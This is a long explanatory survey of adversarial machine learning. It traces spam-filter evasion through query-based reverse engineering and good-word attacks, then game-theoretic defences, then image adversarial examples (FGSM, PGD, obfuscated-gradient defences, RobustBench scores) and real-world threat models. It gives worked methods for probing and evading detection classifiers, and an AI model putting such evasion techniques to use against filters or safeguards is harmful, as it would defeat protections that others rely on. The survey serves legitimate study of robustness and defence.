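Spammers can also make better guesses without feedback. In a 2004 mailing-list post, *spam classification breaker*, Graham-Cumming reported looking at uncommon words that appeared near his email address on the web. About 40% of them were "pure ham", meaning that his filter associated them only with legitimate email. This worked less well than the web bugs, but it needed no test messages. Wittel and Wu added common English words to a short spam message. With 100 such words, the filter SpamBayes accepted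 943 of 1,000 versions and was unsure about the other 57, while another filter, CRM114, caught every version. Graham-Cumming noted that critics objected to the test emails, which had few of the headers that most Bayesian filters rely on.

### The reverse-engineering task

In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) framed this kind of probing as a mathematical problem called adversarial classifier reverse engineering (ACRE). The spammer starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it accepts, and can send any other message and see whether it is blocked. The spammer knows which features the filter uses but not how much weight it gives them. Lowd and Meek admit that this is an idealization, since a spammer would have to guess at least some of the features.

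The spammer does not need to learn everything about the filter. The aim is to find an accepted message that is as close as possible to the ideal sales pitch, and a linear cost function measures how close it is:

a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|

Here xᵃ is the ideal message, x is the message sent, and aᵢ is the cost of changing feature i by one unit. If the features are words and every aᵢ is 1, the total cost is the number of words added or removed, which is the L0 distance.

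A type of filter is "ACRE k-learnable" if some procedure always finds an accepted message that costs at most k times as much as the lowest-cost one, using only polynomially many queries. "Polynomially many" means that the number of queries grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, which includes the number of features and the number of digits needed to write down the filter's weights. For example, if the number of queries grows with the square of the number of features, doubling the features quadruples the queries. Trying every combination of yes-or-no features would double the queries with each feature added.

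Some filters resist any such procedure. Suppose a filter accepts exactly two messages, and the spammer has been given the one less useful to them. They can find the other only by a lucky guess or by searching through all the combinations of features. Nobody would want this filter for email, but Lowd and Meek's main results concern linear classifiers, a type that people did use and that includes naive Bayes. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold.

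### Searching for the boundary

The procedure is simplest when features can take any numerical value. Suppose a filter measures links per 100 words and the percentage of letters that are capitals. It doubles the first number, halves the second, and blocks a message if the sum is above 12. The spammer doesn't know the two multipliers or the threshold. The spammer's ideal message has 5 links per 100 words and 20% capitals, so the filter scores it 20 and blocks it. The spammer also has a message that the filter accepts, with 2 links per 100 words and 4% capitals.

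The spammer first changes the blocked message into the accepted one, a feature at a time. With 2 links and 20% capitals the total is 14, and the filter still blocks it. Reducing the capitals to 4% gets it accepted, so capitals must matter, and the boundary lies somewhere between 4% and 20%. The spammer now keeps testing the midpoint of the remaining range:

| Links | Capitals | Verdict | Boundary lies between |
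|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12% | accepted | 12% and 20% |
| 2 | 16% | accepted | 16% and 20% |
| 2 | 18% | blocked | 16% and 18% |
| 2 | 17% | blocked | 16% and 17% |

Four queries have narrowed a range of 16 points to one, and ten more would narrow it to about a thousandth of a point.

The boundary is at 16% capitals. The spammer steps back to 15%, which leaves room for one more point of capitals, and then raises the number of links until the filter blocks the message, just above 2.25 links. A quarter of a link uses up as much room as one point of capitals, so a link has four times the weight of a point.

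Suppose that removing one link costs the spammer 3 and removing one point of capitals costs 1. Removing links then lowers the message's weight by 4/3 per unit of cost, and removing capitals lowers it by 1. The spammer goes back to the ideal message and removes links until the filter accepts it, which happens when one link remains, at a total cost of 12. Removing only capitals would have cost 16, and any mixture would have cost something in between.

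With more features, the spammer repeats the search for each one and then changes only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost. Lowd and Meek proved that this method gets as close to the minimum cost as the spammer likes, in polynomially many queries. The proof assumes that a feature can change by any amount, but a real message cannot have fewer than zero links. The minimum-cost attack here makes one large change, which an L-infinity limit would forbid. Under that limit, an attacker would make a small change to every feature with nonzero weight.

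### When a word is either present or absent

Most spam filters of the time checked only whether words were present, so a spammer could add or remove a word but not adjust its value gradually. Lowd and Meek proved that even determining whether a given word can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete. A word with a tiny weight matters only if other words can bring the total almost exactly to the threshold. Finding such a combination is as hard as the subset-sum problem of choosing numbers from a list that add up to a given target.

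The spammer can still get spam past the filter with few changes, without learning the weights. The procedure treats the accepted message as the ideal spam message plus a list of changes, and shortens the list in two ways. It undoes any unnecessary change, and it replaces any two changes with a single new one if the filter still accepts the result. It stops when neither step works. If all changes count equally, the final message has at most twice the minimum number of changes. If another accepted message had fewer than half as many changes as the final one, its most useful change would lower the spam score by more than the final message's two least useful changes combined, so a replacement would still be possible.

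The procedure can stop too early. Suppose a spammer has to lower a message's score by 3.0, and the current disguise consists of three words worth 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9. Two other words, worth 1.8 and 1.3, would be enough. But replacing the two weakest words with the 1.8 word lowers the score by only 2.9, so the filter blocks the message and the procedure stops at three words.

Lowd and Meek tested a faster version on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that their recipients had labelled. One was a naive Bayes filter, and the other was a maximum entropy ("maxent") filter, which also adds up weights but chooses them to separate spam from legitimate email as well as possible. The spammer could use 23,000 dictionary words, the 1,000 most common words in the training email, or 1,000 random ones. Each row of the table covers 1,000 attempts to disguise a message, leaving out those that failed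 at the start.

| Filter and word list | Words changed: median / most | Median cost relative to cheapest | Queries: median / most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, dictionary | 23 / 723 | 1.136 | 261,000 / 6,472,000 |
| Maxent, dictionary | 10 / 49 | 1.167 | 119,000 / 646,000 |
| Naive Bayes, common | 34 / 761 | 1.105 | 25,000 / 656,000 |
| Maxent, common | 12 / 72 | 1.108 | 10,000 / 95,000 |
| Naive Bayes, random | 31 / 759 | 1.120 | 23,000 / 755,000 |
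| Maxent, random | 12 / 64 | 1.158 | 9,000 / 78,000 |

The worst disguise needed 1.5 times the minimum number of word changes, within the guaranteed factor of 2. However, 16.3% of the naive Bayes attempts and 27.6% of the maxent attempts failed because swapping words in the body of the email never changed the filter's verdict. Lowd and Meek thought a spammer could usually avoid this by altering the subject line or starting from different messages.

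### Word lists that work more than once

Lowd and Meek's *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* studies a spammer who wants a list of words to reuse in many messages, since sending thousands of test emails to disguise a single message makes little commercial sense. The spammer finds a message that the filter only just blocks, then adds dictionary words to it one at a time. Any word that gets the message accepted goes on the list. A longer search finds the strongest words by also adding a spammy word to the message and checking which good words outweigh it.

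The table shows how many words it took to get half of the blocked spam through, with the number of queries in brackets.

| Method | Naive Bayes | Maxent |
|---|---|---|
| Best guess without queries | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First good words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Strongest good words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The guesses in the first row are words common in ordinary English text but rare in spam. They came from Reuters news articles for naive Bayes and from Usenet discussions for maxent. The Reuters words did much worse against maxent, where a spammer would have needed 735 of them. Without queries, a spammer would not know which source to use. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, probably because so many spammers were already adding them.

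The maxent filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes when nobody was attacking it, but it was easier to defeat with queries because it gave some words very large weights. Lowd and Meek trained another version with smaller weights. Attacks on that version needed 60% to 100% more words, but it was still more vulnerable than naive Bayes.

Querying a spam filter is more worthwhile when more people use it. Lowd and Meek considered 100,000 test emails reasonable for getting 10 million messages through, while even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. Feedback is also easier to get from a shared filter. Blocking remote images would have stopped Graham-Cumming's attack, but a spammer who opens an account with the same email provider can check the inbox to see which test emails got through.

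### What the guarantees need

The proofs apply to linear classifiers that do not change during the search. They also require consistent answers and include no penalty for queries, which a deployed service can restrict.

Deliberately giving some wrong verdicts at random is a weak defence. If a filter does this a fixed share of the time, the spammer can send each test message several times and go by the majority verdict. The filter's owner could add errors only near the boundary between spam and legitimate email, but the spammer might infer from the inconsistent verdicts that a message is close to it. Either way, the filter makes more mistakes on ordinary email.

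Frequent retraining was the only defence that Lowd and Meek found effective. They disguised spam with words from lists of 1,000 that they had found by querying the filters. Naive Bayes then blocked 63% to 87% less spam, and maxent blocked over 99% less. They retrained the filters on 5,000 messages that included spam disguised in this way, giving those messages extra weight. On another 5,000 messages, both filters blocked about as much disguised spam as they had blocked ordinary spam before the attack.

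The spammer in this test could not query the retrained filter. The result therefore shows the advantage of moving last, as in the 2004 game. Lowd and Meek say they "assume (and hope!)" that owners can retrain faster than spammers can find new words. Their filters blocked 10% of legitimate email, partly because volunteers had labelled some of it inconsistently. Reducing this to 5% made the filters more vulnerable to added words, so a filter that people would tolerate might be easier to beat than the ones in the tables.

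### Looking for a stable outcome

If both sides keep adapting, the game may never end, as when Dalvi and colleagues' filter alternated between two levels of performance. Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton (2010), in *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries*, looked for a point where neither side gains by changing. They used a Stackelberg game, in which the attacker moves first and the filter's owner sees the move and responds by retraining. Unlike Dalvi and colleagues' spammer, who planned against the old filter, this attacker anticipates the retrained filter.

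An introductory example is malware that sends spam from infected computers. A detector raises an alarm when a computer exceeds a daily email limit. The attacker earns more by sending more spam, but sending too much triggers the alarm. The detector's owner can lower the limit, but if it is too low, the detector will flag uninfected computers. The two sides can reach a point where the attacker sends the most profitable number of emails and the owner has no reason to lower the limit further.

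Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues then simulated a classifier that uses one measurement, which averages 5 for innocent objects and 1 for malicious ones. Without an attack, the best classifier is wrong 0.22% of the time. The attacker can multiply the malicious values by a constant, but gains less from each object the more its value changes. Without this penalty, even a retrained classifier misses a substantial share of the malicious objects. As the penalty rises, the attacker changes the values less, and the error rate falls almost to 0.22%.

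A system's owner should judge a feature by how well it works after attackers have adapted to it, because a feature that separates the classes well at first may become useless if attackers can easily change it. Owners can sometimes make a feature harder to fake, as when a lender checks whether applicants own their homes.

The model assumes that each side knows the other's payoffs, and that the owner sees the attack before responding and keeps the same type of classifier. The outcome is stable only if the attacker expects the owner to retrain after every change to the attack, because the attacker might do better by changing it again if the filter stayed fixed. The owner also needs examples of undisguised attacks, and Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues suggest using spam from the mid-1990s.

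### When a filter should choose at random

Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, extended the reverse-engineering results well beyond linear classifiers. They proved that if an owner can efficiently learn a filter of a given type from examples, an attacker can efficiently learn to copy it. The attacker collects messages with the filter's verdicts and trains on them, just as the owner trained on messages labelled spam or innocent. The attacker's task is easier in one way, because the owner's filter is of that type and fits the verdicts perfectly.

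However, this result measures the copy's accuracy on ordinary messages. A copy that agrees with the filter on 99% of ordinary email could still be wrong about the strange messages a spammer writes, so the theorem, unlike Lowd and Meek's, does not guarantee that the spammer can evade the filter with only small changes to a message.

One possible defence is to train two filters and choose between them at random for each message. If they disagree on 10% of messages and the owner uses each half the time, an attacker who copies either one will mispredict 5% of the verdicts. In Vorobeychik and Li's experiments with Enron email, random choice made copying less accurate, but the benefit faded as the owner trained on more data, probably because the two filters became more alike.

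Whether to randomize depends on the attack. In a targeted attack, the attacker finds one input that is certain to beat one of the filters. If the filters disagree on a share Δ of inputs, Vorobeychik and Li assume that this input beats the other filter with probability 1 − Δ. Suppose the owner uses filter 1 with probability p and the attacker aims at filter 1. The attack succeeds with probability

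p + (1 − p)(1 − Δ)

The attacker will aim at whichever filter the owner uses more, so the owner's best choice is to pick between the two at random with equal probability, even if one is less accurate. The attack then succeeds with probability 1 − Δ/2, where Δ is the fraction of inputs on which the filters disagree. If they disagree on 10% of inputs, the attack succeeds 95% of the time. Randomizing protects accurate filters less because they rarely disagree. An attacker who can find an input that gets past both filters will always succeed.

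For indiscriminate attacks, which affect a broad range of inputs, the owner should usually use the more accurate filter, because the attack does similar damage to either one and switching to the worse filter only adds mistakes. Vorobeychik and Li consider spam closer to an indiscriminate attack, and spear phishing (fraudulent email tailored to a particular victim) closer to a targeted one.

In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio let the defender choose from all possible classifiers instead of two. The attacker and defender move at the same time, and a caught attacker keeps the reward from the attack but incurs a fixed penalty. They found that in a Nash equilibrium the defender generally has to randomize. The defender can do this by choosing a threshold at random and raising an alarm when the attacker's reward from the observed behaviour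 would exceed it.

In one example, a normal user accesses a target 20 times on average and never more than 100 times. The attacker earns 1 for each access and loses 120 if caught. The defender chooses thresholds so that, above a certain level, each extra access raises the chance of an alarm by 1/120. The expected loss from one more access is then 1, the same as the attacker's gain from it. If the chance rose more slowly, the attacker would access the target 100 times.

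The attacker hides among the heavier normal users. In the example, one in five users is an attacker, and the defender loses 140 for each false alarm. By the formulas, the attacker usually accesses the target between 23 and 28 times. The attacker chooses each number from 24 upwards in proportion to how often normal users reach that number. About 36% of the time, the defender raises no alarm, whatever the user does.

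If the payoffs are right, the defender's average result cannot fall below the equilibrium value, whatever the attacker does. Dalvi and colleagues' aware filter had no such protection against a spammer who behaved unexpectedly. But Dritsoula and colleagues say their model does not fit a spam filter that hides blocked messages, because a spammer earns nothing from an email that nobody sees. They think it better suits malicious apps, which can make money from advertisements or collect personal information before an app store removes them.

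## Image classifiers and the limit on pixel changes

Researchers who modelled spam filters assigned a penalty to each change and let the spammer decide how much total penalty to accept. Those who study image classifiers usually set a maximum size for the change instead, with no penalty for changes within it.

### From the smallest change to a fixed limit

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, were not working on security. They were testing a common assumption, that a network which classifies an image correctly will also classify nearly identical images correctly. For an image x and a chosen wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r that produces that label:

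minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m

Here f is the classifier, m is the number of pixel values, and ‖r‖₂ is the L2 distance between the two images. The last condition keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1. Solving this exactly is hard, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the model's loss. The loss is large when the model gives the label l a low probability.

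"Intriguing properties of neural networks" reported that, for every image and network tested, a barely visible change could cause a misclassification. AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled a series of altered photographs "ostrich". On handwritten digits, changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel reduced the accuracy of small networks to zero. Random noise averaging 1.0 per pixel made the digits almost unreadable, yet the networks still classified about half of them correctly. The direction of a change therefore mattered far more than its size. Images built to fool one network also produced a 20.3% error rate in a second, smaller network, while slightly larger random noise caused no errors.

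Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) replaced the L2 distance with the L-infinity limit in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Digital images often store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which discards any finer detail. A classifier should not change its answer if no value changes by more than this precision, and a limit ε on the largest single change expresses this condition directly.

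This argument justifies an ε of about 1/255, but the usual limits today are 4/255 or 8/255 for photographs, and a well-known test on handwritten digits uses 0.3, or about 76 brightness levels. Goodfellow and colleagues allowed large changes to digits because nearly every pixel is either ink or blank paper, so people can still read a digit after every pixel has changed by 0.25. The larger limits all depend on this separate reason, that the change doesn't alter the correct label.

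### Why tiny changes add up

An attacker can raise a linear classifier's total by adding ε to every pixel value with a positive weight and subtracting ε from every value with a negative weight. Each change raises the total, so with n pixel values and weights of average magnitude m, the total rises by εmn.

Images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, have 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 inputs. If the average weight is 0.01 and ε is 8/255, the shift is

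(8/255) × 0.01 × 3,072 ≈ 0.96

Each value contributes only about 0.0003. But if the original image's total was −0.4, the attack raises it to 0.56, and the logistic function then gives a score of 0.64 instead of 0.40. A photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 49 times as many inputs, so with the same average weight the total would shift by 47.

Random changes mostly cancel out. If every weight had size 0.01 and each value moved up or down by 8/255 at random, the total would typically shift by 0.017, about 55 times less than under the attack. This helps explain why the networks that Szegedy and colleagues tested withstood heavy noise but not tiny, carefully chosen changes.

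Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they come close, because designers choose components that behave linearly to make training easier. An attacker can then treat the gradient as if it were a list of weights. The resulting attack, the fast gradient sign method, needs only one gradient calculation:

change = ε × sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

J is the loss, θ the model's parameters and y the correct label. With ε = 0.25, this attack made one network misclassify 89.4% of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. For a linear classifier that distinguishes 3s from 7s, the method finds the most damaging change exactly, and it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

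The linear explanation is disputed. Many networks consist of a large number of linear pieces joined together, and the simplest form of the explanation requires an image and its altered version to lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the path between them crosses many pieces, typically more than a path in a random direction does. That rules out the simplest form, but the attack could still work if the slope changes little from one piece to the next.

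A recent proof relies on a slope of this kind. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, studied convolutional networks, a type widely used for images, with random parameters and two possible answers. The sign of the output determines the answer. In outline, they show that three things are very likely:

- The output is no larger than some constant a.
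- The gradient has a length of at least C.
- Within a distance of 2a/C from the image, the gradient changes by at most C/3.

The gradient's length therefore stays above 2C/3. An attacker who moves against the gradient for a distance of 2a/C lowers the output by at least 4a/3, which is more than a, so a positive output becomes negative. For typical images, this distance is roughly a constant times the length of the image vector divided by the square root of the number of inputs. Daniely and Mehalel describe this distance as essentially the smallest possible, and they prove that a single gradient step is enough.

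The theorem covers untrained networks with a fixed number of layers and smooth components. It shows that a network can be vulnerable without having learned anything wrong from its data, but it does not establish how trained networks behave.

### How the game works

In the standard game, the defender commits to a model and the attacker knows all its parameters. For each test image, the attacker looks for the change δ that maximises the loss:

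maximise L(f(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The researcher then measures the model's robust accuracy, which is the share of the changed images it still classifies correctly. Its clean accuracy is the share it classifies correctly when the images are unchanged.

The usual search method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps and cuts back any change that exceeds the limit. Suppose the limit ε is 8/255, the step is 2/255, and a pixel value is 5/255 above its original level. If increasing the value would raise the loss, the next step brings the change to 7/255. Another step in the same direction would bring it to 9/255, so the program cuts it back to 8/255. The program updates all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image in this way at every step.

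A weak search misses some damaging changes and makes the model look more robust than it is. Gilmer and colleagues note that computing robustness exactly is NP-hard in general, so running attacks gives only an upper limit on a model's true robustness. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses a fixed set of four attacks called AutoAttack, which has no settings that a researcher could choose poorly. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the leaderboard's standard tool.

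### Training on attacked images

The main defence is adversarial training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on an equal mixture of ordinary digits and digits altered by the fast gradient sign method, generating new attacks as the network changed. Its error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same maximum size hardly helped. Two versions of it left error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%, because random noise seldom shifts an image in a damaging direction. Adversarial training also slightly reduced the error rate on ordinary digits, from 0.94% to 0.84%.

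In 2018, Madry and colleagues trained models against the stronger PGD attack. Their method looks for parameters θ that minimise the average worst-case loss:

minimise over θ the average of [maximum over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y)]

The attacker solves the inner maximization and the defender solves the outer minimization. Dalvi and colleagues trained their spam filter against a spammer who still expected the old filter. Here, each round of training uses attacks on the current model, so the simulated attacker can respond to every change the defender makes.

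This takes much more computation than ordinary training. With the common choice of ten PGD steps, each round takes nine times as much, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

### Defences that failed

Many other defences did well in their designers' tests but failed once somebody designed an attack for them. An early example was defensive distillation, which trains a second network on a first network's output probabilities. Existing attacks failed against it, but in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) Carlini and Wagner built new ones and showed that it gave little protection.

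*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, whose designers had claimed they withstood white-box attacks. Seven depended on obfuscated gradients, which means that an attacker could not get a useful gradient but damaging changes still existed. The paper's attacks fully circumvented six of these seven and partly circumvented the other, within the limits each defence's designers had set.

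For example, a defence might round each pixel value to the nearest tenth before classifying the image. Raising a value from 0.52 to 0.53 does not change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. The attacker can run the image through the rounding step as normal but calculate the gradient as if rounding had changed nothing. The rounded image is close to the original, so this gradient is usually good enough.

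Other defences alter the image at random before classifying it, so a gradient computed for one alteration may be wrong for the next. The attacker therefore averages the gradient over many random alterations. Some defences instead run the image through a long series of calculations, which can make the gradient vanish or explode. The attacker then searches only among images that these calculations leave unchanged, and so does not need to compute a gradient through them.

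Under these attacks, four of the seven defences had an accuracy of 0%, and the others had 5%, 9% and 55%. Three of these figures are for defences tested alone, although their designers had proposed combining them with adversarial training. The two defences that did not obfuscate gradients both used adversarial training. Madry and colleagues' method kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.031 (about 8/255), and the attacks did not contradict its designers' claims. The other kept 15% accuracy at about half that limit.

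Designers could have noticed some of these problems earlier with two checks. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so if black-box attacks succeed more often, the white-box attack was badly designed. An attack with no limit on pixel changes should always succeed, because it can replace the whole image, so one that fails is also faulty. Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 defences that three papers, including this one, had shown to be weaker than first reported.

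Even a good attack can give misleading results if it is badly programmed. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) compared 102 attacks by how close each came to the best result from all of them combined. One version of PGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another. A designer who tested a defence with the second library could greatly overestimate its strength.

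Robust accuracy is also an average, which can hide very weak cases. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) deliberately mislabelled 1% of CIFAR-10's training images and then trained a model with Madry and colleagues' method. Where the model had learned the wrong label, a change of at most 8/255 per pixel value restored the correct one in 91.10% of cases. An ordinary attack at the same limit succeeded 36.82% of the time. Jung and Szyller had chosen images they expected to be easy to flip, and the attack pushed each one back towards its true category. The 91.10% success rate is therefore evidence that very weak cases exist, but it is little evidence of how common they are in normal use.

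### Scores in 2026

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared undefended models with all 186 adversarially trained models on four RobustBench leaderboards. The table shows the most robust model on each leaderboard. CIFAR-100 has 100 categories of small photographs, and ImageNet has 1,000 categories of larger ones.

| Images and limit | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Best undefended model, clean |
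|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.00% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.50% |

The CIFAR-10 score has risen by about 28 points since Athalye and colleagues measured 47% in 2018, but an attacker who obeys the limit can still fool the best model on the RobustBench leaderboard with about a quarter of the images. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so better ones may exist elsewhere. But *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem as still largely unsolved.

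Part of the difference in clean accuracy exists because the best undefended models use better designs. When Bunzel compared models of the same or a similar design, adversarial training was associated with an average drop in clean accuracy of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet, all under the L-infinity limit.

Whether that loss is worth accepting depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose a share p of the images comes from attackers who obey the limit, and the best undefended CIFAR-10 model gets all of those wrong. The robust model gains 75.28 points on the attacked images and loses 5.9 on the rest, so it does better overall if

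75.28p > 5.9(1 − p)

This requires p to be above 7.3%. With the ImageNet figures, p has to be above 16.4%.

An attacker could also ignore the limit and submit ordinary photographs until the model gets one wrong. At the error rates in the table, this would take about 16 photographs on average with the robust CIFAR-10 model and 200 with the best undefended one. Gilmer and colleagues concluded that a defence which increases ordinary errors should be assumed to make a system less secure. Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed on this point, arguing that the number of errors matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and use them against other models. The fast gradient sign method, for example, reliably produces errors, though very few of all the possible ones.

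Larger models and more data help, but only up to a point. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on computer-generated images and fitted a formula to the results:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as N and D grow, but E does not. Better image quality lowers E, but even with perfect images the formula predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%. Getting close to that level would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. The estimate assumes the training methods of the time, so a better algorithm could change it.

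### Harmless changes that the limit forbids

A row of pixels crosses a sharp edge from black (0) to white (1), and someone moves the picture one pixel to the right:

- before: 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1
- after: 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1

The fourth pixel has changed by 1, the full range and about 32 times the limit of 8/255, yet hardly anyone would notice the difference. The L2 distance has the same problem. If the edge runs from top to bottom of a CIFAR-10 image, the move changes 96 values by 1 each, giving a distance of 9.8, about 20 times the leaderboard's L2 limit of 0.5.

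A larger ε doesn't solve this. At ε = 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, because no pixel value is more than 0.5 from the middle of the range. Allowing the edge to move would require ε = 1, which would also let the attacker replace the image with any other. So a model with high robust accuracy may still fail when someone moves the camera slightly.

### Changes that alter the correct answer

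The game assumes that the original label is still correct after the change. This assumption might fail for handwritten digits with a limit of 0.3. An attacker can fade ink from 1 to 0.7 and darken blank paper from 0 to 0.3, and people might read the resulting image as a different digit. Images of different digits in the collection are well over 0.3 apart by L-infinity, which supports the assumption, but that comparison doesn't cover new images that an attacker creates.

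In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) changed images slightly, in ways that altered the category according to human labellers but not according to the model. Some of the models had a mathematical proof that no change within the limit could alter their answer. The proofs were valid, so these models were guaranteed to keep their original answer, which was wrong for the changed images.

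Tramèr and colleagues also showed that defences against the usual attack make this second kind of error more common. A model trained to give the same label after every change smaller than ε will also do so when the change alters the correct label. Standard robust accuracy does not count these errors, and it marks the model wrong for giving the new, correct label.

Bartoldson and colleagues found the same problem on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 8/255. In a small study, they showed people images that AutoAttack had altered to fool their best model. They estimated that people would score only about 90% on the whole attacked test set, because the original label no longer fitted roughly one image in ten. One altered horse, for example, no longer looked like a horse to the participants. A perfect score would therefore require a model to disagree with people, and the current 75% is about 15 points below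 human performance.

### Robustness that does not carry over

A model can withstand one kind of small change and fail against another. On a CIFAR-10 image, changing all 3,072 values by 8/255, the L-infinity limit, gives an L2 distance of 1.74, more than three times the L2 leaderboard's limit of 0.5. Changing a single value by 0.5 is within the L2 limit but is about 16 times the L-infinity limit. A model's training under one limit may therefore not have included attacks that only the other allows.

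In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) found trade-offs, in theory and in experiments, when one model must withstand several kinds of change. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) presents a way to train against several norms together. It also notes that Tramèr and Boneh do not mention restarting their attacks from different random points, so some of their accuracy figures may be too high.

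*Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from the CIFAR-10 L-infinity leaderboard and reported that the worst-case gap across norms averaged 23.5 percentage points. A single leaderboard score can therefore greatly overstate how well a model handles small changes in general.

Gilmer and colleagues dropped the requirement that changes be small. They tested Madry and colleagues' model for handwritten digits, which nobody had broken under its own limit of ε = 0.3 despite many attempts. The attacker could change the background by any amount but had to leave the digit alone. The background was every pixel more than two steps, counted horizontally and vertically, from a pixel brighter than 0.7. The digits remained easy to read, but the model's accuracy fell to 0%.

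In a second test, they drew a line across the image at a random position and angle, and repeated this until the model made a mistake, which took a median of six attempts. This attack required no knowledge of the model's gradient, parameters or training data.

Neither test contradicted Madry and colleagues, who had never claimed that their defence would resist such changes, and Gilmer and colleagues were not surprised by the result. The images were so far from the originals that a limit large enough to include them would also have included images of other digits. Improving the model's score against attacks within the usual limit was therefore unlikely to help against these attacks.

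### The case for a simple rule

The main advantage of the L-infinity limit is that it is exact. Anyone can check whether an attack stayed within it, so Athalye and colleagues could show that defences failed at the task their designers had set. If the rule had been that a change must look harmless, the designers could have objected that the attacks went too far. A shared limit also lets researchers compare models from different years and measure progress. Rando and colleagues say this is much harder with language models, where attacks have no comparable limit.

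The limit was also meant to be artificial. According to Gilmer and colleagues, who included Goodfellow, it was intended in the 2014 paper as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, in the hope that a solution would carry over to harder ones. A model that fails when every pixel changes imperceptibly is unlikely to withstand an attacker with more freedom, so Rando and colleagues call robustness within such a limit necessary but not sufficient. Strictly, it is necessary only for images whose correct label still applies after the change. At a limit of 8/255, that excludes about a tenth of CIFAR-10's attacked images.

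So far, solutions have mostly not carried over as hoped. The best defences train on the same attack that the test uses, and Gilmer and colleagues found that the gains did not seem to extend to other threat models. The 2014 paper had also suggested that vulnerable classifiers do not learn the true concepts behind their labels, which raises the possibility that robust models classify images more as people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) examines models trained at ε = 4/255 and finds that robustness alone does not guarantee human-like classification.

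## Stop signs, licence plates and faces: does the pixel limit match a real attacker?

Papers on defences against small pixel changes often mention a practical danger, such as a driverless car that misreads an altered stop sign. Gilmer and colleagues found well over fifty papers that used the standard rules, under which the attacker receives a random image and may change it only slightly. These papers only occasionally mentioned a real-world case and almost never discussed one at length. Gilmer and colleagues therefore examined the usual scenarios, asking whether the rules fitted each one and whether someone with that goal would prefer an attack that involved no machine learning.

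### The stop sign

In the most common story, the attacker wants self-driving cars to crash at a junction. This attacker doesn't need to be subtle, and can scratch the sign, put stickers on it or alter whatever is around it. Ivan Evtimov and colleagues demonstrated the danger with stop signs that had clearly visible stickers. The stickers count as a small change only under the L0 distance, because they covered a limited part of the sign.

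Designing such stickers takes expertise, and they may not work on the model inside a particular car. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that the attacker could instead cover the sign with a picture of another sign, put a bag over it or knock it over. Knocking it over works against every classifier, in any light and from any angle. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a car's designers have to plan for missing ones anyway. If a defence against tiny changes makes the car misread ordinary signs more often, it may not be worth having.

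The disadvantage of knocking a sign over, for an attacker, is that it also affects human drivers, so somebody will probably report it. A few stickers might stay up for months, but they only have to look like ordinary vandalism to last that long, and ordinary vandalism can change a pixel by any amount.

Evtimov later reached much the same view as Gilmer and colleagues. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) draws on full access to deployed systems with millions of users. The researchers found that much less sophisticated attacks were more likely than computed pixel changes and just as hard to defend against. Physical attacks were also unstable on video. In some frames the model's output was close to what the attacker wanted, and in others the effect disappeared.

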